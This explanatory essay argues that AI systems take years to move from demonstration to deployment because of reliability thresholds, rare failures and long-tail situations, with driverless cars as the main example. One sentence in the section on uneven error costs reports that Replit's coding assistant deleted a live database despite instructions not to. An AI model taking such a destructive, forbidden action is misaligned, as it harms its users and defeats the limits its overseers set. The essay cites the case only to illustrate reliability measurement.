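# Why AI That Works in Demonstrations Takes Years to Deploy: Reliability Thresholds and Rare Failures

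## What separates a demonstration from a deployed system

AI systems often perform a task well in demonstrations years before they can do it unsupervised for paying customers. This delay matters for forecasting because an impressive demonstration tempts people to assume that a product will soon follow. Driverless cars are the standard example, and one of their early demonstrations took place in 1995.

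On July 23 of that year, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, two robotics researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, left Pittsburgh for San Diego in a minivan steered by a computer, a trip they called "No Hands Across America". Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) reports that the van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or about 98%. The steering program, RALPH, estimated the centre of the lane from lane markings, road edges, ruts and even the position of the car ahead in video images. The researchers had to take the wheel for a while because of fresh asphalt without markings, low sun and shadows. They also worked the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

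Later in 1995, a German test car drove more than 1,600 km with cameras guiding its speed as well as its steering, and it reached 180 km/h on an empty stretch of Autobahn, according to Dyna-Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*. Automating the pedals was therefore not the main obstacle, yet the public could not hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel until about 25 years later. Better computers, sensors and maps account for some of that time, but they do not explain why a system that could already do 98% of the steering was still so far from deployment.

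In 2015 a car from the automotive supplier Delphi travelled 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York and did 99% of the driving itself, Carnegie Mellon University reports. That share was only one percentage point higher than in the 1995 crossing. The comparison understates the progress, because the 1995 van automated only the steering, but share of miles also seems a poor measure. The 50 miles that the van did not steer itself may have been one long stretch of bad road or several hundred brief takeovers, and the takeovers would be a much bigger obstacle to running the van without researchers aboard.

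### Failure rates and nines

A demonstration shows a system on chosen or typical cases, with people ready to step in or the failures left out. Deployment is routine use by customers or the public, on whatever cases arise. The 1995 trip was a demonstration because the researchers wanted to show that automated highway driving was practical, and two experts sat in the van. The researchers were not hiding the system's failures, and part of their purpose was to collect data on unfamiliar roads to improve the program.

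People usually describe a demonstrated system by its average accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. For deployment, the failure rate is more useful. It counts failures per unit of use, such as a mile, a patient or a task. If both figures use the same unit, the failure rate is 100% minus the accuracy, but the two leave very different impressions. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point of accuracy but cuts failures tenfold. Engineers call each tenfold cut a "nine", after the digits in the success rate, and count 90% as the first.

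The table gives the results for a system that people use 10,000 times a day.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per day | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 | 365,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 36,500 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 | 3,650 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 1 every ten days | about 37 |

Whether ten failures a day is tolerable depends on how much harm each one causes. A film recommendation service could run with ten bad suggestions a day, but a taxi company would soon be shut down if its cars crashed that often.

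Someone who tries the system once can hardly tell these rows apart. If a car completes 90% of its rides without a mistake, nine in ten visitors will see a perfect drive, and at 99.999% nearly all of them will. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that an early Waymo car had driven him around Palo Alto perfectly in about 2014. He thought the technology was very close, "and then it still took a long time".

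Many of the remaining failures come from edge cases, which are rare situations that a system was not built for or has seldom encountered. RALPH's unmarked asphalt was one. Jochem recalled that by Las Vegas the van had driven on five or six types of road, and the two men felt very confident in the program. Five or six types are manageable, but public roads also have a long tail of many kinds of rare situations, each unlikely but together common. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and each occurs once in a million miles. A test driver could reasonably ignore any one kind, but a car would encounter one of the 10,000 every 100 miles on average.

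A large fleet regularly encounters even events that are individually rare. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that its cars handle "one in a million events" every week and that nobody can find every edge case on the road.

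### Supervised and unsupervised use

Use is unsupervised when no person checks each output or stands ready to take over at once. Otherwise it is supervised, and the person supplies part of the reliability. Take a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, with an attentive supervisor who catches 99 failures out of 100. Together they fail once in 100,000 uses. Three of those five nines belong to the machine and two to the supervisor. Send the supervisor home, and the operation drops from the bottom row of the table to the row above, with a hundred times as many failures, although the software is exactly as good as it was the day before. (The sum also flatters the supervisor, since people get bored watching a machine that is nearly always right.)

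This is why a technology can be useful for decades in one role and unusable in the other. Pomerleau and Jochem's company sold a version of RALPH that warned drivers of commercial vehicles when they were drifting out of their lane. The human did the driving, so a missed warning left the driver no worse off than without the system.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, does not think a company can reach full autonomy by gradually improving a supervised system until the person becomes unnecessary. *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov* (Buteau, 2026), a collection drawn from interviews, quotes him calling driver assistance and full autonomy "fundamentally two different problems". In a 2026 talk partly transcribed in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he said that cameras alone are a reasonable choice for an assistance product, but that for full autonomy at well above human safety, weak sensors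 give "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Waymo calls the hope of evolving one into the other a "false summit", which Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, interprets as a criticism of Tesla.

Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so, and Karpathy, who worked for Tesla, told Patel that he expects Tesla's approach to scale better. Both sides of this dispute over sensors accept that a car with a driver ready to take the wheel has met a much lower standard than a car without one.

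### How much work each nine takes

Karpathy explains the long gap between a demonstration and a product as a "march of nines", now a common shorthand, in which each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first nine and still needs the second, third, fourth and fifth. In about five years at Tesla, he said, his team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more to go.

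Equal work per nine produces steady progress on a logarithmic chart, but each nine prevents only a tenth as many failures as the one before. In the system with 10,000 daily uses, going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents 900 failures a day, the next nine prevents 90, and the one after that prevents 9. A team can work as hard and as well in its sixth year as in its second while the average accuracy barely moves, and an outsider watching that average would think the project had stalled.

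Dolgov gave a harsher estimate at an event held by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, saying that a working demonstration is at best 1% of the work. The wording comes from Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-written summary of the talk, so it may not be exactly what he said.

Google's self-driving project began in 2009 with around a dozen engineers and a Prius carrying off-the-shelf sensors, according to the University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"* (2025). Buteau writes that the team aimed to drive 100,000 autonomous miles and to complete ten specific 100-mile routes without anyone intervening. It met both goals within 18 months. By Summify's account, getting from there to a large commercial service took roughly 15 years.

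By those dates, the demonstration took 18 months, about a tenth of the whole period. For it to be only 1% of the effort, an average later year must have taken about ten times as much work as an early one. A project that started with a dozen people could easily have grown that much, so the 1% figure is believable, but it is a round number from a talk, and nobody has published the data behind it.

The two men also disagree about how the work grows from one nine to the next. If a finished product needs five nines and the demonstration achieves the first, Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work makes the demonstration a fifth of the total. For the demonstration to be only 1%, each nine would have to take nearly three times as much work as the one before. Summify attributes a stronger claim to Dolgov, that the nines after 90% or 99% require an order of magnitude more effort.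 If that meant a tenfold rise at every step, the demonstration would be about a hundredth of 1% of the total.

This difference matters a lot to a forecaster. Karpathy's pace at Tesla was about two years per nine, and if it holds, a forecaster can multiply the number of missing nines by two years. If each nine takes more work than the last, that method gives dates that are too early, unless the team or its tools grow just as fast. Neither man reports how failure rates changed with hours worked, and Karpathy was openly unsure how many nines his own team had achieved. Their testimony is therefore weak evidence for any particular formula, but it is good evidence that the work after a demonstration exceeds the work before it, probably by a lot.

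### Average scores and worst cases

By 2022, language and image models were improving quickly, but Google's driverless car project, which had started several years before the deep learning boom, still had no large-scale service. One explanation offered that year was a difference in how performance is measured. Researchers judge most models by their average performance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, but a driver has to avoid disaster even on the worst day.

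A rough comparison with human drivers gives an idea of the gap. On MNIST, an easy benchmark of handwritten digits, the best models get about 99.9% right. The test set has only 10,000 images, a handful of them ambiguous, so it is too small to measure reliability much beyond that. Redwood Research, an AI safety group working specifically on worst-case behaviour, reached about 99.997% with a text generator. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in ten billion ends in a death. That is 99.99999999% reliability, or ten nines, compared with three for the MNIST models and between four and five for the text generator.

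The figure of ten nines is rough, because it assumes 100 decisions per mile, which is a guess. If that guess is ten times too high, the human driver loses only one nine. A more serious problem is that the comparison counts every misread digit as a failure but counts only fatal mistakes on the road. People often drift out of lane or misjudge gaps, usually without consequence, because the road has shoulders and other drivers brake. If one driving mistake in 10,000 were fatal, humans would make one mistake per million decisions, or six nines. That is still well ahead of the models, but by a margin engineers might hope to close.

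Deaths per mile is itself an average, taken over an enormous number of miles, so "worst case" is not quite the right name for it. It differs from a benchmark score because it counts the failures people care most about, over enough use for them to appear. A benchmark of 10,000 problems is too small to do that for a failure that happens once in a million uses.

### The explanation and its rivals

Together, these points offer an explanation for the quarter-century delay. Every use of a system has a reliability threshold, the failure rate below which that use becomes acceptable or worthwhile. Average performance becomes impressive years before the failure rate falls below the threshold for unsupervised use. A demonstration shows average performance but reveals very little about the failure rate, so a forecaster who extrapolates from demonstrations will predict deployment too early.

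If this explanation is right, the delay should be longer for tasks where errors are more serious. Karpathy said that many tasks have no large gap between demonstration and product because failure in them has minor consequences. Systems should also reach the public first in supervised roles or in restricted settings where unusual events are rarer. A long delay for a harmless task, or a quick unsupervised release for a dangerous one, would count against the explanation.

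The delay has other possible explanations. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade may have gone into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who is waving traffic down the road. On this view, today's general models already have much of this ability, so automating the next industry might be more like moving a driverless car to a new city than repeating the whole history. Karpathy was not convinced that the models already have so much of it, and he pointed to the gaps they still had in late 2025. He also named obstacles that have little to do with reliability. He thought Waymo's service was not yet economical, and law, insurance and public acceptance each take time. Any of these could delay deployment for years, even if the car were reliable enough.

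## How the cost of errors sets the reliability required

A company that uses an AI system can pay someone to check every output, or it can let the outputs go out unchecked. The cheaper choice depends on the failure rate p, the cost c of checking one output, and the cost L of an error that nobody catches. Assume for now that the checker catches every error and fixes it at no extra cost. Checking then costs c per output. Going without a checker costs pL per output on average, because a share p of the outputs are wrong and each wrong one costs L. Unsupervised use is cheaper when pL is smaller than c, or in other words when

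p < c/L.

The ratio c/L is the reliability threshold. It doesn't depend on the AI system, so the same system can be reliable enough for one job but not for another. The table gives the threshold for four jobs, using rough guesses for the costs only to show the scale.

| Job | Cost of a check (c) | Cost of an uncaught error (L) | Threshold (c/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | $0.50 | $10 | 1 in 20 |
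| Deciding on a refund | $2 | $200 | 1 in 100 |
| Reading a medical scan | $20 | $1 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Driving a taxi for a mile | $1 | $10 million | 1 in 10 million |

For the taxi, the check is a driver at the wheel who earns $20 and covers 20 miles each hour, and the error is a fatal crash.

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses at each of the four jobs. It is already much more reliable than it needs to be to write emails and decide refunds alone. To read scans alone, it would have to fail 50 times less often. To drive the taxi, it would have to fail 10,000 times less often, which is four more nines. At the pace Karpathy described at Tesla, about two years per nine, that would take another eight years. Better estimates of the costs would shift these numbers, but the email and taxi thresholds are more than five nines apart, so the estimates would have to be very wrong to close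 the gap.

### Imperfect checkers, irreversible harm and clustered errors

If a checker catches only a share d of the errors, checking prevents losses of pdL instead of pL, and the threshold rises to c/(dL). With a radiologist who catches half of the system's mistakes, the threshold doubles from 1 in 50,000 scans to 1 in 25,000. A worse checker is easier to justify removing because the hospital would be paying $20 a scan for half the protection. The rule only identifies the cheaper option, and both options may harm too many patients. If the hospital instead set a limit of one missed cancer per 50,000 scans, the system could fail once in 25,000 scans with that radiologist checking, but only once in 50,000 without a checker.

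The rule also uses a single number for L, although one system can make both trivial and very expensive mistakes. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, fails at 1% of its tasks. Of every 100 failures, 99 cost $1 each to fix and one deletes a database worth $100,000. The average failure then costs about $1,000, nearly all of it from the deleted database. Eliminating every trivial failure would raise the agent's success rate from 99% to 99.99% but save the user almost nothing.

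*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for this reason. It multiplies the probability of a violation by its severity, reports the result separately, and treats any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. One of its examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Averages are also a poor guide when a loss is permanent. A company can absorb a thousand losses of $1,000 spread over several years, but a single loss of $1 million may bankrupt it, and later successes cannot reverse a patient's death.

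Errors that cluster cause a similar problem. Using the average cost pL means assuming that ten failures do ten times the harm of one, whether they happen over a year or in one afternoon. One stalled robotaxi is a nuisance, but a street full of them can block a fire engine. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen describe several mass strandings, including one reportedly caused by a nearby concert that had overloaded the mobile phone network.

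The cars in a driverless fleet share one computer driver, so they can all make the same mistake on the same day, which human drivers rarely do. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that a bad software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. A good safety record from before the update would not predict those crashes.

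### Targets in traffic, aviation and industry

People usually judge driverless cars on American roads against the record of human drivers. An estimated 36,640 people died in traffic in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. Nobody chose these rates as a target, and they vary a lot by road. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, according to Koopman and Widen. A driverless car that stays on safe roads could therefore beat the national average while driving worse than the people around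 it.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets the permitted probability of each "failure condition" on an airliner according to its severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
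| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each row is 100 times stricter than the one above. Under the c/L rule, that step would be right if each class of failure cost 100 times as much as the one before it.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all systems together to cause fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

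The figure thus applies to one kind of failure, and the FAA warns that it is not a goal for the accident rate. The total for all systems, one severe accident per 10 million hours, is the better comparison with driving. If cars average 30 miles an hour, Americans have one road death per 3 million hours of driving, so the aviation target is about three times as strict per hour, not 300 times. (A plane crash usually kills more people, of course.)

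The FAA also requires that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe, and it does not let a manufacturer use a calculated probability to dismiss a failure that experience shows can happen. Calculated probabilities are most reliable for parts that break at random and at a known rate. A driving program that misreads an unusual scene has not broken in this way, so the probability of its mistake is much harder to estimate credibly.

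Factories and chemical plants grade protective equipment, such as emergency shutdown systems, by safety integrity level. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists four levels, each ten times stricter than the last. For equipment in continuous use, level 1 means a probability of failure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per hour, and level 4 means between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Equipment that acts only when something goes wrong is graded by its probability of failure each time it is needed, which at level 4 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A shutdown system that a plant needs once a year can therefore reach the top level with about four nines (99.99%) of reliability, because it has so few chances to fail, whereas a taxi has to drive correctly all the time.

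### How safe is safe enough?

For driving, the break-even rule allows more deaths than few people would accept. A driverless taxi would realistically replace an ordinary driver, who also has fatal crashes, at a rate h. If removing the driver saves s dollars per mile, the company gains overall as long as the car's rate of fatal crashes is below h + s/L. With the taxi costs above, s/L is 10 deaths per 100 million miles and h is about 1, so the company would break even with a car roughly ten times as deadly as a human driver. Even if it paid $10 million for every death, most of the people killed would not be the ones who had saved the money.

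Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, considered a much milder version of this trade in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). She wrote that cars slightly less safe than human drivers might be worth allowing because passengers would gain useful time and early deployment might speed up improvement. She also noted that a public backlash after a crash could end the industry.

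Most of the argument since then has been about how much safer than people the cars should be. Koopman and Widen cite Liu and colleagues (2018), who found that people might tolerate a car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. A hundredfold improvement adds two nines of reliability, which would take four more years at Karpathy's pace. A fivefold improvement adds about 0.7 of a nine, which would take a little under a year and a half. A forecaster who assumes that deployment starts when the cars match human drivers could be one year or four years too early, even if they predict the technology's progress perfectly.

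Koopman and Widen think no single multiple is enough. They accept that a driverless car should cause no more harm than human drivers in comparable conditions, but they add five requirements. The car should not shift risk onto vulnerable people, and it should not drive in ways that would count as negligent in a human. Its maker should follow the industry's own safety standards and satisfy regulators about specific dangerous behaviours as well as the car's overall record. Deployment should also be ethical and fair.

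Koopman and Widen's reasoning is partly legal. Courts judge the case in front of them, so a driver who has saved 1,000 lives is still answerable for a homicide. If a driverless car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, its excellent average safety record is no defence, and Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer responsible as if it had been the driver. They also want safety comparisons to include every crash, regardless of blame, because robotaxis that brake for no visible reason could be hit from behind twice as often as human drivers without ever being legally at fault.

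Who gets hurt also matters. Koopman and Widen quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which driverless cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, yet the public might well refuse the trade. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a more extreme case, in which driverless cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. He does not expect anything like this to happen. The example shows that people care about more than the total, but it is weak evidence of how they would react to a less extreme pattern.

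In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and David Groves (2017) argued for allowing driverless cars sooner. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer long-term deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives.

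Little of that 1.1 million comes from the initial 10% advantage. About 37,000 Americans died on the roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that stayed 10% safer would save at most 3,700 lives a year, or 185,000 over 50 years, even if they replaced every human driver on the first day. The rest depends on the cars getting much better and on drivers switching to them, which takes decades in either scenario. Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster when they drive more miles on public roads. If developers could learn as much from simulations or from cars with safety drivers, they would have less reason to launch when the cars are only 10% safer, although a late launch would still delay the switch.

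The model also needs the public to put up with the early crashes. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash could "grind the industry to a halt" and thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND says that this had no influence on the report.)

Koopman and Widen assume that a good average will not prevent such a backlash, and there is some evidence for this. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. Cruise suspended its operations. Koopman and Widen do not estimate how many people would die while companies worked to meet the extra requirements, which Kalra and Groves set out to measure. Koopman accepts that his approach may save somewhat fewer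 lives at first. He does not ask for perfection, and he sees no reason to hold back a car that meets every requirement. He disagrees with Kalra and Groves mainly about cars that are safer than the average driver but still have a dangerous behavior that their makers could fix.

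## Why rare situations keep causing failures

When a driverless car makes a mistake, its developers can study the recording, retrain the software and send the fix to every car in the fleet. Eliminating mistakes this way still takes more than a few years, and a simple model of how often different situations occur shows why.

### A model of the long tail

Suppose every situation on the road falls into one of many types, ranked from most common to rarest. The type at rank k occurs with a frequency proportional to k^−α, where α is greater than 1. With α = 2, the tenth type is 100 times rarer than the first, and the hundredth is 10,000 times rarer. A smaller α makes the tail heavier, meaning that rare types make up a larger share of all situations. Suppose also that the car handles every type it has encountered before and fails on every type that is new to it.

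The car's failure rate is then the share of situations that are still new to it. After n encounters, it has probably met most types with a frequency above about 1/n and few of the types below that. The boundary lies at a rank proportional to n^(1/α). The frequencies of all types beyond rank K add up to a total proportional to K^−(α−1), so the failure rate is proportional to

n^−(1−1/α).

The formula comes from *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021), a DeepMind paper that tries to explain how neural networks' errors fall with more data. With α = 2, the failure rate is proportional to 1/√n, so cutting it tenfold (adding one nine of reliability) takes 100 times as much experience.

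| α | Failure rate is proportional to | Experience needed for one more nine | Experience needed to go from one nine to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−2/3) | About 32 times as much | 1 million times as much |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much | 100 million times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much | 1 trillion times as much |

These values of α are only examples. To measure α for driving, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as one type of situation. Long tails are common elsewhere. In the first 20,469 words of a book that Hutter analysed, more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. He also notes that large neural networks had shown exponents below 1/2, which would mean more than 100 times as much data for each additional nine of reliability. Those networks mostly worked with text and images, so they are only a rough guide to driving.

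### How nines could still arrive at a steady pace

Karpathy's "march of nines", in which each nine takes the same amount of work, can be consistent with this table if experience grows exponentially. At his pace of two years per nine, a car's total experience would have to grow tenfold every year for α = 2, and about 32-fold for α = 1.5. A young company can manage that for a while by adding cars, and better tools can help by learning more from each mile. If growth in data and improvements in tools no longer keep up that rate, each nine takes longer than the last.

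Adding nines of reliability by driving more miles would become impractical fairly soon. With α = 2, Waymo would have to go from its 200 million driverless miles to 20 billion for one more nine and to 2 trillion for a second, which is roughly seven months of driving by everyone in the United States. With α = 1.5, the second nine would take 200 trillion miles, or about 60 years of American driving.

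Karpathy's rule does hold exactly for a different kind of list, one with only m types of situation, all equally common. The failure rate after n encounters then falls as e^(−n/m), so each additional nine of reliability takes the same number of encounters, about 2.3 × m. That number may be manageable or hopelessly large, depending on m.

### Koopman's ceiling on drive, fail and fix

Koopman used lists of this kind to criticise the industry's usual method of driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, he imagined a car that meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

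Suppose a test car meets a surprise once every 1 million miles and drives 1 billion miles in total. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the car meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turns up only once every 100 billion miles. The car still meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds. Even if the developers fix every one, they have dealt with only about 1% of the kinds, and the car now goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

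By the formula for equally common types, each added nine of reliability takes 230 million miles with the short list and 230 billion with the long one. The car's failure rate at the start of testing is the same in both cases, so developers can't use it to tell which list they face. They can learn more by checking whether the same types of failure recur. If nearly every failure in the test log is of a new type, most of the types on the list have yet to appear.

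Koopman called this limit the heavy tail ceiling. In his position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he concluded that it could prevent the drive, fail and fix method from ever reaching acceptable safety. He wanted cars to detect unfamiliar situations so that they could stay safe without understanding them. His second case is deliberately extreme. On real roads, some surprises are more common than others, and developers will find and fix those first, so a billion miles of testing should gain them more than 1%.

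The ceiling also explains why problems appear after a company has finished testing. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would encounter a once-in-100-million-mile event about once in 20 years. A commercial fleet of 20,000 cars with the same annual mileage per car would encounter it about ten times a year. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn another batch of quirks into regular problems. A company with ten cars mostly has to avoid hitting things, but with 100 it starts to encounter wet concrete and towed vehicles.

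A growing fleet also learns faster, but perhaps not fast enough to keep the number of failures down. Suppose a company increases both its yearly mileage and its total experience tenfold. With α = 2, failures per mile fall to about a third of what they were, but the cars drive ten times as far, so the company has about three times as many failures a year. The public sees more incidents although each car has become safer. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 American cities that keep meeting situations they have no script for. Without the mileage, such reports don't reveal whether the cars are getting better or worse. (New cities also bring types of situation that were rare or absent in the old ones, which the model ignores.)

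### Generalisation and other gaps in the model

The biggest omission in Hutter's model is generalisation, the ability to handle a new situation because it resembles familiar ones. A driver who has seen a sofa fall off a truck does not need to see a wardrobe fall off to know how to respond. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, partly because of this omission.

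The history of driverless cars suggests that the omission matters a lot. Google's early team had driven about 100,000 miles by the time its car could complete 100-mile routes without anyone intervening. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) reports that by 2021, the best cars in California's test records went about 50,000 miles between disengagements, when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. With α = 2, this roughly 500-fold improvement should have taken 250,000 times as much experience, or 25 billion miles, which is over 100 times what Waymo had driven without a human driver by 2026. The comparison is crude, because companies report their own disengagements and choose where to test. Still, the gap is so large that generalisation, simulation and better sensors must explain much of the improvement.

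Generalisation may shift the curve without making it steeper. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies networks trained on artificial data in which simple features combine into larger patterns, as letters combine into words. Such a network can recognise a new combination of features it has already learned. When the features themselves had a long tail, the error still fell with the same exponent as in Hutter's model after a long initial phase. If driving data behave the same way, a car that generalises well starts from a better position but still needs 100 times more data for each additional nine at α = 2. Whether they do is an open question, since real roads are much messier than the artificial data.

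Combinations of ordinary objects can also be harder to handle than they look. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, and the car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to cross if necessary, and then go. In the other, a construction worker is holding the sign, and the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car that recognises 100 ordinary things can meet 161,700 combinations of three, and it cannot determine in advance which of them change what it should do.

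In other ways, the model understates the difficulty. In the model, one encounter is enough to learn from, but Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails to remove a bad behaviour, as happened with Waymo's cars around school buses. The model's list of situations also never changes, although new vehicles, road layouts and local customs keep appearing. On the other hand, the model counts every unfamiliar situation as a failure. A car that slows down or requests help may get through many of these situations without harm, provided it detects that they are unfamiliar. Koopman considers this detection a hard technical problem, because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly these cases.

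### The curse of rarity

Even a single kind of dangerous event can be hard to learn if it is rare enough. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They argue that it is the real difficulty people are describing when they talk about the "long tail" of rare situations, and that the exact shape of the tail is not essential.

The argument depends on how neural networks learn. A network improves through many small adjustments to its parameters. At each step, the training software uses a batch of examples to estimate which direction of adjustment would help most, called the gradient. Most moments of driving are uneventful and contain little information about how to avoid a crash. If one moment in a million is dangerous and each batch holds 1,000 moments, then about 999 out of 1,000 batches contain no dangerous moment, and the adjustments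 they produce are mostly noise as far as safety is concerned.

Liu and Feng quantify the noise in the gradient estimate. Let p be the share of examples that are dangerous, and assume the others contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Ignoring the uneventful examples then leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If the typical size of an example's contribution is also unrelated to whether it is dangerous, ignoring them cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/p. With p at one in a million, a network that learns from everything needs at least a million times as many examples for an equally precise gradient. The problem also worsens as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

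A ratio of a million to one is realistic. Liu and Feng report that common examples often outnumber rare ones by more than that in safety-critical perception tasks, while the standard remedies for unbalanced data handle ratios below about 1,000. The assumption that uneventful driving contributes nothing is less realistic, because a network can learn from ordinary traffic what a pedestrian looks like and how quickly a car can stop, which is useful in an emergency. The true penalty is therefore probably smaller than a million. Liu and Feng say they made the assumptions to keep the analysis clean, and they note that people learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training. They see better generalisation and reasoning as one possible solution, along with training on more rare events and preventing dangerous situations from arising.

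### Making rare events common

If dangerous moments are too rare on the road, developers can produce them in a simulator. Discarding the uneventful data instead is difficult because someone has to decide which moments were dangerous. Crashes alone are not enough, as Liu and Feng explained in 2022. The data should also include near misses, because they show what the car did right.

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues applied the idea to testing in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated vehicles around the test car to make dangerous moves when those moves would be most revealing. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the method removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light. To recover the true crash rate, the simulator must correct for the extra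 danger. If it makes other drivers cut in 1,000 times as often as they really do, each resulting crash counts as only a thousandth of a crash. The method estimates crash rates faster by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, so at best 1,000 simulated miles can give as good an estimate as 100 million ordinary ones.

The Michigan group later built the method into TeraSim, an open-source simulator that Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) used to test Autoware, a free self-driving program. Each hazard in TeraSim has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a simulated driver who comes within 20 metres of a car moving at least 5 metres per second more slowly has a small chance of failing to brake. Over about 6,000 test runs, Autoware crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate for human drivers. Autoware had perfect information about nearby objects and traffic lights, so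 the failures came from its planning, not its vision.

In one crash, a car cut in front of a car driven by Autoware, which braked to a complete stop and then pulled away so cautiously that the car behind ran into it. The engineers had not written this sequence as a test case, which partly answers the objection in Koopman's 2018 talk that a simulation only tests things someone has thought of. But Autoware crashed every 240 miles, so ordinary testing would also have exposed its weaknesses quickly. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the simulator can find the failures of a car that crashes once in a million miles.

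The corrected crash rate can only be as accurate as the simulator's figures for how often people make dangerous moves. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded driving with the bell curves that many traffic models use. Accelerations more than five standard deviations from the model's prediction were on average about 70,000 times more common than the bell curve predicted. A power law gave a frequency close to the observed one. A simulator built on bell curves could therefore look realistic in normal traffic but give a very inaccurate crash rate.

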